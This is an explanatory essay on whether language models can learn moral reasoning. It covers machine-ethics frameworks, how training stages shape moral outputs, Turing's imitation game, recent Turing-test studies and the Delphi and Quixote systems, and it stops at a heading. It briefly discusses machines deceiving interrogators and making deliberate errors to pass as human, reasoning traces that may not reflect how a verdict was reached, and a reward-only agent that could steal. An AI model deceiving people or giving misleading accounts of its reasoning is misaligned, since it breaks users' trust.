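# Can machines learn moral reasoning from human-written text?

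## What it would mean for a machine to learn moral reasoning

Machine ethics is the study of how machines ought to behave towards people, and of whether engineers can build a computer or robot that makes moral judgements. A moral judgement is a verdict that an act, a person or a state of affairs is right, wrong, good or bad. For decades the field consisted mostly of philosophical argument and a few prototypes that handled narrow cases. Language models have changed the field's subject matter because they will give a moral judgement, with reasons, on almost any case a user describes. These models are neural networks that learn, mostly from human writing, to predict the next piece of text, and developers then usually train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

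Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such a system reasons morally, that is, whether it reaches its judgement by identifying and weighing the considerations that bear on the case. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but a good deal of it arises because people use the same words for different claims.

### Machine ethics and Moor's four kinds of agent

Machine ethics deals with what machines do, whereas the older field of computer ethics deals with what people do with their computers, such as copying protected work or collecting private data. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) made this distinction in *Why Machine Ethics?* and illustrated it with driverless trains. If a runaway train will kill five workers on one track and a child on the other, should the control system take that into account? Attributing the machine's choices to its programmers does not settle the matter,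 because hundreds of engineers may contribute to one machine, and they commonly find that they cannot predict how it will act in a new situation. The paper therefore proposes that some systems should assess the ethical acceptability of their own options. Allen, Wallach and Smit saw the engineering task as getting machines to act "as if they were moral agents", and deliberately put off the question of whether a machine could be genuinely ethical, which is now the subject of much of the argument about language models.

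The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), sorted machines by the role ethics plays in what they do. An ethical-impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not, such as a digital watch that helps its owner to be on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, as a cash machine does when it is designed to pay out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what to do, including when principles conflict. Moor took his example from fiction, citing Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before they act. A full ethical agent, such as a normal adult human, does all this and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (its thoughts are about things).

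Moor thought research should aim for explicit agents, which he described as acting from ethics and not merely according to it. A cash machine acts according to ethics, but nothing in it represents honesty or theft.

Language models fit this scheme awkwardly. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of the field, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) identify an explicit agent by normative premises found directly in its programming or reasoning process. No line of a language model's code states that lying is wrong, but the model can write out premises about lying before it gives a verdict, and Moor allowed that a machine might acquire ethical insight through neural network training. Whether a language model looks like an explicit agent therefore depends on whether the premises it writes help produce its verdict. Full agency is less contested at present. According to *Specifying Agent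 Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024), most experts think that no existing computational system is a full moral agent to any meaningful extent.

### From programmed principles to learned judgements

Researchers have tried two main ways of getting ethics into a machine. In a top-down approach, engineers translate existing moral principles into a program. A utilitarian program, for instance, would list the available actions and estimate the intensity, duration and probability of the pleasure or pain each would cause for each person affected. It would multiply the three figures for each person, add up the products for each action and select the action with the highest total. In a bottom-up approach, the system receives many cases, with labels or rewards that indicate the right answer, and adjusts itself until it gets them right, without anyone writing down the principles.

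The top-down approach had problems early on. The arithmetic of the utilitarian program is easy, but Wendell Wallach pointed out in *The Challenge of Moral Machines* (2009) that the inputs require extensive knowledge of the world, human psychology and the effects of actions. The consequences of any action are also essentially limitless, so a principle that depends on all of them may be impossible to compute, as Allen and colleagues observed. Other principles recommend incompatible actions, or none. Asimov's robots, for example, must obey human beings, but two people can give conflicting orders. Similarly, "do not lie" and "do not hurt your friends" conflict for someone whose friend has written a dreadful novel, and a program containing both rules needs a further rule to choose between them. It also needs to recognise what counts as hurting someone. People seldom specify their moral knowledge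 in enough detail for concrete cases, and Tolmeijer and colleagues warn that the interpretation needed to fill the gap can lose or distort a principle's meaning.

The bottom-up approach did not look much better at first. In 2009 Wallach judged that the learning algorithms of the day were far from matching even very young children. More data and computing power later made neural networks successful at many tasks, and researchers in machine ethics began using them too. Older systems usually needed a person to restate each case in logical or numerical form, and so to pick out the morally relevant facts in advance. Language models removed this obstacle because they accept cases written in ordinary sentences. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained a language model on 1.7 million human judgements of everyday situations, in a system called Delphi.

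The move to learning from cases had drawbacks, and it did not refute the older approach. A system that learns from cases may pick up the wrong rule, or fail on cases unlike those it has seen. Engineers can often verify a program of explicit rules with established methods, but *Specifying Agent Ethics* notes that for a learned system they get only probabilistic results that rest on strong assumptions. *A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* gives predictable behaviour and decisions open to inspection as its two motivations for the rule-based approach. A rule-based system has these advantages only in situations its rules cover, and learned systems handled a wider range of situations.

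Hybrid methods combine learning from data with a programmed moral theory. For example, a machine might learn how much people value different outcomes and then apply the theory to those values. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) describes the aim of hybrid methods as a "reflective equilibrium", the philosopher John Rawls's term for adjusting principles and particular judgements to each other until they agree.

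### Five claims about one answer

Suppose a user tells a language model that a friend has written a dreadful novel, is about to quit his job to write full time, and has asked the user for an honest opinion. The model answers that praising the book would be wrong because the friend is going to stake his income on the reply. An observer impressed by this answer might conclude any of the following.

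1. The model predicts human verdicts: most people, given the case, would say the same.
2. The model gives sound verdicts: praising the book really would be wrong, or at least that is a view a reasonable person could defend.
3. The model gives sound reasons: the friend's income does count against the lie.
4. The model reaches its verdicts because of those reasons: had the friend been writing for fun, with no job at stake, the change would have altered how the model arrived at its answer.
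5. The model is a responsible moral agent: it can itself act rightly or wrongly, and others could fairly blame it for bad advice.

None of these follows from the one before it. Accurately predicting people's moral judgements does not guarantee sound verdicts, because majorities have been badly wrong. Tolmeijer and colleagues give the example of slavery, which people in large parts of the world accepted until about a century and a half ago. A sound verdict can come with a poor reason or no reason, as when someone repeats good advice without understanding it. A speaker can also give an excellent reason that had nothing to do with the decision, a common practice called rationalisation. Even a system whose verdicts did depend on the right considerations might not be something it makes sense to blame. The philosopher Kenneth Himma, whose definition Tolmeijer and colleagues report, requires a moral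 agent to be able to choose freely, deliberate about what it ought to do, understand moral rules, and apply them correctly in standard cases. He also thinks it must be conscious.

A machine shows moral performance if it produces morally appropriate outputs, whatever the process. It also has moral competence if it produces them because of the morally relevant considerations, which means those considerations must affect the output. Sound verdicts and sound reasons show performance but not necessarily competence, since a stated reason is also an output.

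Usage in the literature is looser. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) defines moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, which on its face would cover Moor's cash machine. But the paper sets out to measure more demanding abilities: picking out the morally relevant features of a situation, weighing them, saying why they matter, combining them into a judgement, and noticing when information is missing. In the case of the novel, a competent adviser would see that the job matters and the book's page count does not, and might ask whether the friend has savings. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) also distinguishes understanding moral concepts and reasons from letting that understanding shape one's behaviour. A person who knows that a lie is wrong and tells it anyway has only the understanding, and the same might be true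 of a machine.

Kilov and colleagues use arithmetic to illustrate the gap between prediction and reasoning. Many people believe that division always makes a number smaller, so some of them will say that 8 divided by one half is 4, when the correct answer is 16. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers would have to answer 4 whenever they did, and so would be bad at arithmetic. By the same argument, a system that perfectly predicted people's moral verdicts would reproduce their prejudices and oversights along with their good sense.

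The comparison shows that predicting answers is different from working them out, but it is less help in telling the two apart in practice. Anyone can check 8 divided by one half without asking what most people think, but no check on a moral verdict is equally uncontroversial. Ordinary opinion can be mistaken, experts in ethics disagree, and the law doesn't cover most everyday questions. Snoswell and colleagues go further and argue that reasonable people may often disagree, with no single correct answer. Even so, researchers have mostly relied on comparison with human answers. Of the 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, all but one tested models on their verdicts, 52 compared those verdicts with some reference standard, and only 33 asked the models to justify them. A high score on such a test is therefore usually evidence about prediction, and is evidence about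 soundness only as far as the reference standard is sound.

### How a language model learns from text

Training usually has three stages, each of which rewards something different. The unfinished sentence "Lying to protect a friend's feelings is ..." can illustrate all three.

The first stage is pretraining. Software cuts a very large amount of text, most of it written by people, into short pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. The network reads the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose a sentence in one document continues with "wrong", to which the network had given a probability of 0.20. The training program computes a penalty, the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is about 1.61. It then adjusts the network's internal numbers, often many billions of them, slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty.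 If "wrong" now gets a probability of 0.21, the penalty falls to about 1.56. The program repeats this for an enormous number of tokens.

Pretraining rewards a network for matching the writers, including their disagreements. If 60 per cent of comparable passages continue with "wrong" and 40 per cent with "kind", a network that gives those words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an average penalty of about 0.67. One that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has a higher average penalty, about 0.98. Pretraining thus penalises a network for giving a moral view more probability than its share of the text. The probabilities also depend on context, so the same sentence may continue one way after a page of Kant and another way in a column on etiquette. The network therefore learns something closer to the range of what different writers would say than to a single moral opinion.

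In the next stage, fine-tuning, developers assemble a smaller set of examples, each pairing a request with an answer they would like the model to give. One of them might complete the sentence with "usually a small wrong, though it matters what the friend will do with the answer". As in pretraining, the model is penalized for giving low probability to the tokens in the examples, but it is now learning to match selected answers instead of writers at large. After enough examples, it tends to answer in a similar manner about cases that aren't in the set. Its answers become more like one writer's than they were after pretraining, in a manner determined by the people who chose the examples.

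The third stage is reinforcement learning from ratings. The model writes several completions. One might read "always wrong, without exception", and another "often forgivable, but not if he is about to give up his job". Raters say which they prefer, and developers commonly train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. In the usual formula, if the reward model scores two answers a and b, the probability that a rater prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)), so scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of about 73 per cent. The training program then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, normally with a penalty for changing too much from the original model. The score does not show whether a rater preferred the second completion because it mentions the job, which is the morally relevant fact, or because it sounds warmer.

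Some developers have another model do part of the rating by comparing answers with a written list of principles. This brings a top-down element back into a system that learned most of what it knows from the bottom up. Many recent models also write a reasoning trace, which is text that comes before the final answer. If training rewards only the final answer, it favours traces that lead to well-rated answers but does not guarantee that they accurately describe what produced the verdict.

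No stage, then, directly rewards a model for reaching its verdict because of the right considerations, but a model may still do so. A network that has to continue "347 + 586 =" in a well-edited textbook can memorise some sums, but it will do better across all of them if it develops a way of adding. Likewise, the most effective way to predict or satisfy people's moral judgements may be to respond to what those judgements depend on, such as harm, consent and promises. It may instead be to rely on phrases that tend to accompany approval, which the training objective also allows.

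### Where the positions part

People who think machines can learn moral reasoning often cite Alan Turing's 1950 paper on whether machines can think, which proposed a test by written conversation. Those most hopeful about language models hold that human writing contains a great deal of moral knowledge that a system can learn. Others draw on functionalism, which defines a mental state by what it does rather than what it is made of. They hold that a machine that responds to moral reasons in the right way is reasoning morally, whatever else it lacks. Some critics reply that a system that learns only from text does not understand words such as "cruel" or "promise", because it has no connection to the things they stand for. Others hold that moral judgement requires feeling, or a being that acts and can answer for its actions. A further objection is that, even if a machine fully understands what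 it reads, text records what people think is right, which is not the same as what is right.

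## What Turing's 1950 question does and does not support

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, asked whether machines can think, and he wrote very little there about morality. Telling right from wrong appears once, in a list, and rules of conduct take up about a page. People can still draw on the paper for claims about machine morality in three ways. They can take its question as a model and ask whether machines can learn morality. They can take its test as a criterion, so that a machine counts as judging morally if its answers pass for a person's. They can also read its last section, which describes how to educate a machine like a child, as a plan for teaching machines right from wrong. Each use needs its own argument, because the question could be worth asking even if the test and the teaching plan both failed.

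### Replacing the question with a game

Turing began with "Can machines think?" and almost at once set it aside. To answer it, he would have had to define "machine" and "think". If their meaning lies in how people commonly use them, the question should be answered by a survey such as a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd. He replaced the question with one that he considered closely related and could put in fairly unambiguous words, rather than trying to write a better definition.

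The new question concerns a game for a man, a woman and an interrogator. The interrogator sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and has to work out which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to cause a mistake, while the woman tries to help. Their answers are typewritten so that their voices don't identify them. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Scholars have argued about whether the machine has to pass for a woman. Oppy and Dowe, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, side with those who think it has to pass for a human being of either sex.

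Typewritten answers separate intellectual abilities from physical ones, so a machine does not lose for not looking human. The interrogator can raise almost any subject, and in Turing's examples asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a chess move, and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The witness pauses for about thirty seconds over the sum and gives 105621, which is wrong by a hundred. Turing does not comment on the error, but he later explains that a machine playing the game would make mistakes on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine.

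He then declared the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He gave no separate argument for this, and his reason seems to be the one he started with, that nobody had defined "think" precisely enough for the question to have a definite answer. Still, he did not abandon the question entirely. Readers might doubt that the game was a fair substitute, so he spent the paper's longest section on nine objections to thinking machines. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, sees no contradiction in this, because Turing uses the game to answer the objections.

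Turing also predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning. He expected that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. For the test itself, he proposed comparing how often the interrogator is wrong when a machine plays with how often the interrogator is wrong when the players are a man and a woman. Many later writers have instead treated the five minutes and the 70 per cent as the pass mark. Oppy and Dowe keep the prediction separate from the test, and so does *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a version of the game in which the machine imitates a particular individual.

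### How language models passed

The forecast came true about a quarter of a century late. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers and analysed 1,023 games. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. Interrogators judged GPT-4.5, a model OpenAI released in early 2025, to be the person in 73 per cent of its games, and so identified the real person in only 27 per cent. They chose Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56 per cent of its games and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in 23 per cent.

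These results depended on the models' instructions. The researchers had told both models to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. When they told the models little more than to convince the interrogator they were human, the success rates fell to 36 per cent for GPT-4.5 and 38 per cent for LLaMa. Interrogators were then right in 64 and 62 per cent of games, which would still satisfy Turing's forecast, although the undergraduates alone were right in slightly more than 70 per cent.

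Researchers disagree about whether such an instruction is fair. Gonçalves argues that a machine qualifies for Turing's test only if nobody engineered it specifically to pass, and a ready-made personality looks like that kind of engineering. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some instruction, and that without any, a language model would reveal that it is one. Turing's text gives some support to both positions. He hoped that a machine that had learned from experience would make mistakes as humans do without special coaching, but he also described a machine "programmed for playing the game" that makes calculated errors. He noticed the tension and left readers to reconcile the two passages.

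The length of the conversation also matters. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin (2025) ran the three-player game with GPT-4, an older model, and no time limit. Only one participant mistook the model for the person, and Temtsin suggested that short games might explain the successes others had reported. Jones and Bergen later ran 396 games of fifteen minutes each, and interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human in 59 per cent of its games and LLaMa in 56 per cent. Five-minute games therefore do not fully explain the earlier successes, though Jones and Bergen acknowledge that a test lasting an hour or more might be harder.

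### "Tell right from wrong"

One of the nine objections Turing considers is that machines may do many things, but no machine will ever do X. He lists examples of X he has come across, including being kind, having a sense of humour, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience, and telling right from wrong. He gives page numbers for his replies to several of these, but not for "tell right from wrong", which he never returns to.

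Turing does answer the list as a whole. He thought people rarely support such claims and mostly reach them by generalising from the machines they have seen, each of which was good for one narrow purpose. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly. His answer is fair when applied to morality, because the failure of every machine in 1950 to tell right from wrong was poor evidence that none ever would. But it gives no reason to expect that one will.

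Turing also suspected that these objections are often "disguised forms of the argument from consciousness". If someone explains how a machine might do one of the things on the list, critics are unimpressed because they consider any method a machine could use "rather base". Some people do react to language models this way, but Turing's explanation does not account for every doubt about machine morality. A critic may ask whether a machine's moral verdicts are correct or merely popular without having any view on whether it feels anything. Telling right from wrong requires a standard of right and wrong, and the paper does not offer one.

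"Computing Machinery and Intelligence" gives more attention to whether a machine could enjoy strawberries than to morality. Turing thought it would be idiotic to build a machine to enjoy them, but he conceded that a machine without such pleasures would have more difficulty being friends with people. He did not ask whether it would also have more difficulty understanding what people owe one another.

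### Jefferson's objection and the oral examination

Geoffrey Jefferson, professor of neurosurgery at Manchester, made the argument from consciousness in a 1949 lecture. He said that nobody should treat a machine as equal to a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt" and know that it had written it. He accepted that a mechanism might signal pleasure or grief, which he called an easy contrivance, but denied that it could feel either. In a moral version of this argument, a machine that calls cruelty wrong is making a moral judgement only if it does so because of something it feels about cruelty.

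Turing first answered that if the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine, as the most extreme form of this argument holds, then no one can be sure that anyone else thinks. People avoid this conclusion by what Turing called a "polite convention that everyone thinks", and he saw no reason to hold machines to a stricter standard.

He then proposed an oral examination, like those teachers use to find out whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, the machine has written a sonnet that begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether a spring day would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests a winter's day, which would scan, but the machine says nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick, the genial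 Dickens character, would not mind the comparison. The machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine "an easy contrivance" if it could sustain such answers. He thought Jefferson meant the phrase for devices such as a recording of someone reading a sonnet.

The examination is a good test because each question depends on the previous answer, so prepared remarks soon run out. It would also work for moral questions. In the case of the dreadful novel, an examiner could ask whether praise would still be wrong if the friend had a large inheritance, or whether keeping quiet would be any better than lying. A system that had only stored the verdict would soon struggle with such questions, so one that did well would have shown that it can connect the verdict to the facts that matter and revise it when they change.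 This is the paper's strongest support for the idea that a machine could show moral understanding in conversation.

The result is harder to interpret when the candidate is a language model. Turing was contrasting understanding with a recording, which a language model is not. But it has learned from enormous numbers of conversations in which people defend and revise their moral views, so it might do well by continuing familiar patterns of argument. The philosopher John Searle takes this possibility much further in his Chinese room argument. A student can also pass an oral examination in ethics and still behave unethically.

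Turing's reply does not fully meet Jefferson's demand either. Oppy and Dowe find that Jefferson's lecture conflates several ideas, including that a mind must be aware of itself and that no intellect could exist without desires and emotions. Questions about scansion test whether the machine understands the sonnet, but Jefferson wanted the sonnet to have come from feeling. Turing admitted that consciousness is mysterious but did not think anyone had to solve the mystery before deciding whether machines can think. Whether that also holds for moral judgement depends on whether such judgement consists partly of feeling, as some philosophers maintain.

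### Rules that do not cover every case

Another objection holds that people are not machines because nobody can write a set of rules saying what a person should do in every circumstance. A driver has rules to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but a fault could make both appear together. Stopping is probably safest, yet it may cause some difficulty later. Turing agreed that complete rules of conduct appear to be impossible, even for traffic lights, but he denied that this shows people are not machines.

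Turing distinguished rules of conduct from laws of behaviour. Rules of conduct are precepts a person can consciously follow, such as "Stop if you see red lights". Laws of behaviour are laws of nature as they apply to a human body, such as that a man will squeak if you pinch him. People who lack a complete set of rules of conduct may still be governed by laws of behaviour in everything they do, and in that sense be machines.

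The concession counts against any plan in machine ethics to write down a complete moral code in advance, and so anticipates the trouble that top-down systems later had. The distinction also allows for a machine with no such code. A language model's arithmetic is entirely definite, but it does not include a precept for every occasion on which someone might lie. It doesn't follow that what the model does instead is moral reasoning. A law of behaviour describes what a machine will do, and Oppy and Dowe point out that the original objection shifts between this and what someone ought to do.

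In the same passage Turing described a small program he had written for the Manchester computer. Given a sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to predict the next reply from the earlier ones. He meant to show how hard it can be to discover laws of behaviour by observation. The example raises a problem for inferring moral reasoning from answers alone, because a long record of outputs may reveal very little about the procedure that produced them.

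### Turing's question as a model

Other writers have taken Turing as a starting point for questions about morality. Powers opens *Machines and Moral Reasoning* with the imitation game, then turns to how a computer might process Kant's moral imperative. Beavers starts *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism* from Turing's forecast that people would come to speak of machines thinking. Jiang and colleagues called their paper on the Delphi system *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, which has the same form as the question Turing set aside.

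Copying the form of Turing's question is harmless, but it doesn't support a positive answer. Turing's next step, replacing the vague question with a definite one, is a more useful lesson. Jiang and colleagues in effect did the same by asking how often Delphi would give the same verdict as people on examples it had not seen. Delphi did so 92.8 per cent of the time, against 60.2 per cent for GPT-3, a general language model from 2020. Whether this is a good substitute for the question in the title depends on how close learning people's verdicts comes to learning morality.

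Turing rejected a Gallup poll as a way to settle what "think" means. He was not discussing polls on right and wrong, so his remark does not directly condemn Delphi's method of learning from crowdsourced judgements. But someone who treated Delphi's score as proof that it knows right from wrong would be letting a poll decide a question that is not about public opinion. Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as a descriptive system, one that predicts what people judge. They cite Rawls's reflective equilibrium for their framework, and present Delphi as a step towards the part of it that works from people's opinions. The other part applies principles of justice, which sometimes overrule widely held beliefs.

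Turing's game, like a poll, relies on what average people think, but its interrogators answer a factual question, which of the witnesses is the machine, and the organisers know the answer. A poll on whether a certain lie is wrong has no known answer to check responses against. Moral versions of the game have one because they ask whether a person or a machine wrote a moral judgement, but this leaves open whether the judgement was any good.

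One reading of Turing brings thinking and morality closer together. In a 1948 report, he called intelligence an "emotional concept" and wrote that whether people regard something as intelligent depends as much on their own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. Proudfoot (2022), in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'*, takes him to mean that human responses are part of what intelligence is. On this account, a computer thinks if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in the imitation game, played in the actual world with no restriction on topics. Some philosophers believe goodness and beauty also depend on how people respond to things.

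If they are right, human reactions would help settle moral questions as well as reveal opinion. But Proudfoot rejects the idea that a poll could decide whether a machine is intelligent. Only the responses of suitable people under suitable conditions count, and the game screens out some bias by hiding the machine and making it compete with a person. A similar theory of morality would have to specify whose reactions count, how much those people must know, and what interests might disqualify them, and collecting more judgements would not settle these questions.

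### Success in the game as a criterion

Turing did not claim that a machine must pass the imitation game to think, or that passing proves it thinks. He granted that a machine might do something that should be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, and such a machine could easily lose. On Oppy and Dowe's reading, passing gives good grounds for attributing intelligence, and the strength of those grounds depends on the number and length of the games and the skill of the people taking part.

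The philosopher Ned Block gave the standard reason for not treating success in Turing's test as proof of intelligence. He imagined a creature that looks human but finds every response in a vast table, prepared in advance, of everything anyone might say to it. It could converse perfectly but, Block thought, would have the intelligence of a toaster. Oppy and Dowe report a calculation that a table for just 50 exchanges would need about 10^22278 entries, far too many to fit in the observable universe. Block's example therefore shows that good conversation does not logically guarantee intelligence, but it gives little reason to doubt the intelligence of any machine that someone could build. A language model that holds a long conversation must use a more compact method than such a table, and that method may or may not count as reasoning.

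The games that language models have won are weaker evidence of intelligence than Turing may have expected. He imagined interrogators asking about poetry, chess and arithmetic. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of their five-minute games. Small talk appeared in 61 per cent, and half included questions about social and emotional matters such as opinions, humour and experiences. When interrogators explained their verdicts, they mentioned writing style most often. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems rather than measuring intelligence directly.

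The game is much worse evidence of goodness, and Turing never offered it for that purpose. A machine does well by giving the answer an interrogator expects from a person, whether or not the answer is right. Admitting to a petty grudge may make a witness seem more human, as may getting a sum wrong. Jones and Bergen's interrogators were unusually accurate when they took a witness's lack of knowledge as a sign that it was human. The game also requires the machine to deceive. Oppy and Dowe observe that a machine that refused on moral grounds to lie would lose as soon as someone asked whether it was a machine.

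If a machine answered long and searching questions on moral subjects well, we would have good reason to think it could use moral words and follow moral arguments much as people do. That would not show that it would act morally, since a talented swindler has the same skills.

### The child machine as a plan for teaching

The last section of Turing's paper discusses how to build a machine that could play the imitation game. He estimated that about sixty programmers, each writing a thousand digits a day for fifty years, might manage it if they never threw anything away, and he wanted a quicker method. He proposed programming a machine to simulate a child's mind and then educating it. An experimenter would try one child machine, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. This process resembles evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection.

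Part of the teaching would use rewards and punishments. The machine would be less likely to repeat whatever came just before a punishment signal and more likely to repeat whatever led up to a reward. Turing noted that this does not assume the machine has feelings. Developers now use the same basic principle when they train language models to make highly rated answers more likely.

Turing also saw that rewards and punishments carry very little information. If a pupil received nothing else, their number would limit how much the pupil could learn. A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be very sore by the end. The teacher therefore also needs "unemotional" channels, by which Turing meant ways to communicate in language without reward or punishment.

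Turing's point explains a good deal about how language models acquire their moral vocabulary. One rater's choice between two answers gives at most one bit of information, so 100,000 choices give at most 100,000 bits, equivalent to about 12,500 characters of plain text at eight bits each, or a few pages. Ratings can make a model more likely to say some of the things it has already learned to say about promises and cruelty, but they could hardly have taught it all of them, so most must come from the training text.

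Turing thought a machine could be taught without legs, and perhaps without eyes. He cited Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing in early childhood, to show that education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means. Her example supports the view that a machine can learn a great deal through language, but it doesn't establish that text is enough. Keller had a body, and her teacher spelled words into her hand while she touched the things they named. In pretraining, a model receives text but has no two-way communication with a teacher. At the end of the paper, Turing also suggested that it might be best to give a machine the finest sense organs money can buy and teach it English by pointing at things and naming them.

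Turing's plan comes closest to moral teaching in its treatment of what he called imperatives. He imagined a machine that stores statements and treats some of them as well established. When an imperative becomes well established, the machine automatically acts on it. If the machine has established that everything its teacher says is true, and the teacher says "Do your homework now", it starts its homework. This produces obedience, and it would work just as well if the teacher said "Lie to your friend". Turing allowed that the machine might produce some imperatives for itself, but his example is about preferring a quicker method to a slower one. The scheme doesn't explain how the machine could come to judge that its teacher was wrong.

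The same gap appears in Turing's general description of learning as a search for "behaviour which will satisfy the teacher". A competent arithmetic teacher is satisfied by correct sums, so a pupil who learns to satisfy the teacher learns to add correctly. A teacher of morality may be prejudiced or may prefer agreeable answers, and the pupil would then learn the prejudice or learn to give agreeable answers. Turing added in parentheses that the search could aim at some other criterion, but he didn't say which.

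Turing also expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside the machine, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. This helped him answer the objection that a machine can only do what people know how to order it to do. In moral education, however, this ignorance is a drawback, because a teacher who sees only the answers cannot easily tell whether a pupil has learned to care about honesty or just learned which answers earn a reward.

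In a 1951 radio lecture quoted by Gonçalves, Turing worried about the opposite problem, a teacher with too much control. He said a teacher could easily arrange a machine's experiences so that it developed into a form the teacher had intended all along, and he called this "a gross form of cheating". Developers who fine-tune a model on hand-picked moral answers run some risk of doing this. But parents run the same risk with their children, and Turing did not say how much arranging is too much.

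In another remark from the period, quoted by Proudfoot, Turing said that we should be pleased when a learning machine surprises us, much as we are when a pupil does something nobody had explicitly taught. By that standard, a machine learning moral reasoning should do well on cases its teachers did not foresee. Delphi's score of 92.8 per cent does not show this, because the unseen examples came from the same collection of judgements as its training examples.

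## The case that moral judgement can be learned from text

The case that a language model can learn moral judgement begins with how many moral judgements there are in its training text, which comes from millions of people. People record verdicts in advice columns, court rulings and complaints about their neighbours. They often give reasons, and other people dispute them. Novels and folk tales show what happens when someone breaks a promise, and what the other characters think of it. Many of these cases differ in only one or two respects, so a model can in principle learn which differences change the verdict.

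A system that usually predicts people's moral verdicts on new cases must have found some regularities, because no collection of examples covers every case. If a case can involve any of just twenty facts, such as whether anyone was hurt, whether they had consented and whether someone had made a promise, there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible combinations, and real cases involve far more than twenty facts. The most reliable regularities would be the considerations that people's verdicts depend on. A system could learn these even though nobody has written them down, just as language models learned grammar from text even though most people cannot state the grammar of their own language.

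Disagreement among writers is less of a problem for this argument than it may seem, because text preserves objections to prevailing opinion along with the opinion itself. A learner that reads defences of slavery also reads the abolitionists, who often appealed to principles about cruelty and liberty that their opponents accepted in other cases. People may also settle much of morality through language. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical work by Leon Li and Michael Tomasello, who argue that people use language to start, maintain, revise and coordinate moral norms. If so, a system trained on text has access to a good part of moral life.

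However, the argument does not show which regularities a successful predictor has found. It may have learned only which phrases tend to accompany approval. Since 2016, researchers have built a series of systems that provide evidence of how far the argument holds, though most are now technologically outdated.

### Stories as a source of rewards

Well before language models could discuss a moral problem, Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison of Georgia Tech proposed in *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents* (2016) that a machine able to understand stories could learn a culture's unstated values from them. Georgia Tech (2016) announced the work under the same title and presented it as an answer to the lack of a "user manual" for being human.

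Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl's *Learning from Stories* describes Quixote, a system that turns stories into a reward signal for an agent, a program that chooses actions in a simulated world. Quixote takes many short accounts of the same activity and groups sentences with similar meanings into events. It discards sentences that fit no group and works out the orders in which the events can occur. It then arranges the stories in a tree. Stories that begin alike share a branch until they diverge, so every path from the root is one acceptable way for the activity to go.

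The agent earns a reward whenever it takes an action that leads to the next event on a path. Events that occur in more of the stories bring larger rewards. With a base reward of 10, an event found in 80 per cent of stories would be worth 8. The tree also tracks the agent's place in the story, because otherwise the agent could collect rewards for ever by walking in and out of the same building.

Harrison and colleagues tried this in Pharmacy World, a grid containing a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. The agent had to bring home drugs, preferably strong ones. Buying strong drugs required money and a prescription, but the agent could also steal. An agent rewarded only for coming home with drugs has no reason to pay for them. After 200,000 practice runs, the Quixote agent went to the clinic for an examination, withdrew money from the bank, bought the strong drugs and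 went home. Examinations failed a quarter of the time. If the first one failed, the agent went to the bank and then tried the doctor's office. If that failed too, it bought the weak drugs. It did not steal in any of these cases.

The result is good evidence that engineers can convert stories into rewards, but much weaker evidence that a machine can find moral norms in the stories people actually tell. This is because Harrison and colleagues wrote all 213 stories themselves to define acceptable behaviour, and matched the events to the agent's actions by hand. Real stories contain a lot of theft, some of it by sympathetic characters. The agent also had no representation of why stealing is wrong. It lost one point for any step that did not advance a story, and the penalty was the same for a robbery as for a harmless detour.

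### The Moral Choice Machine

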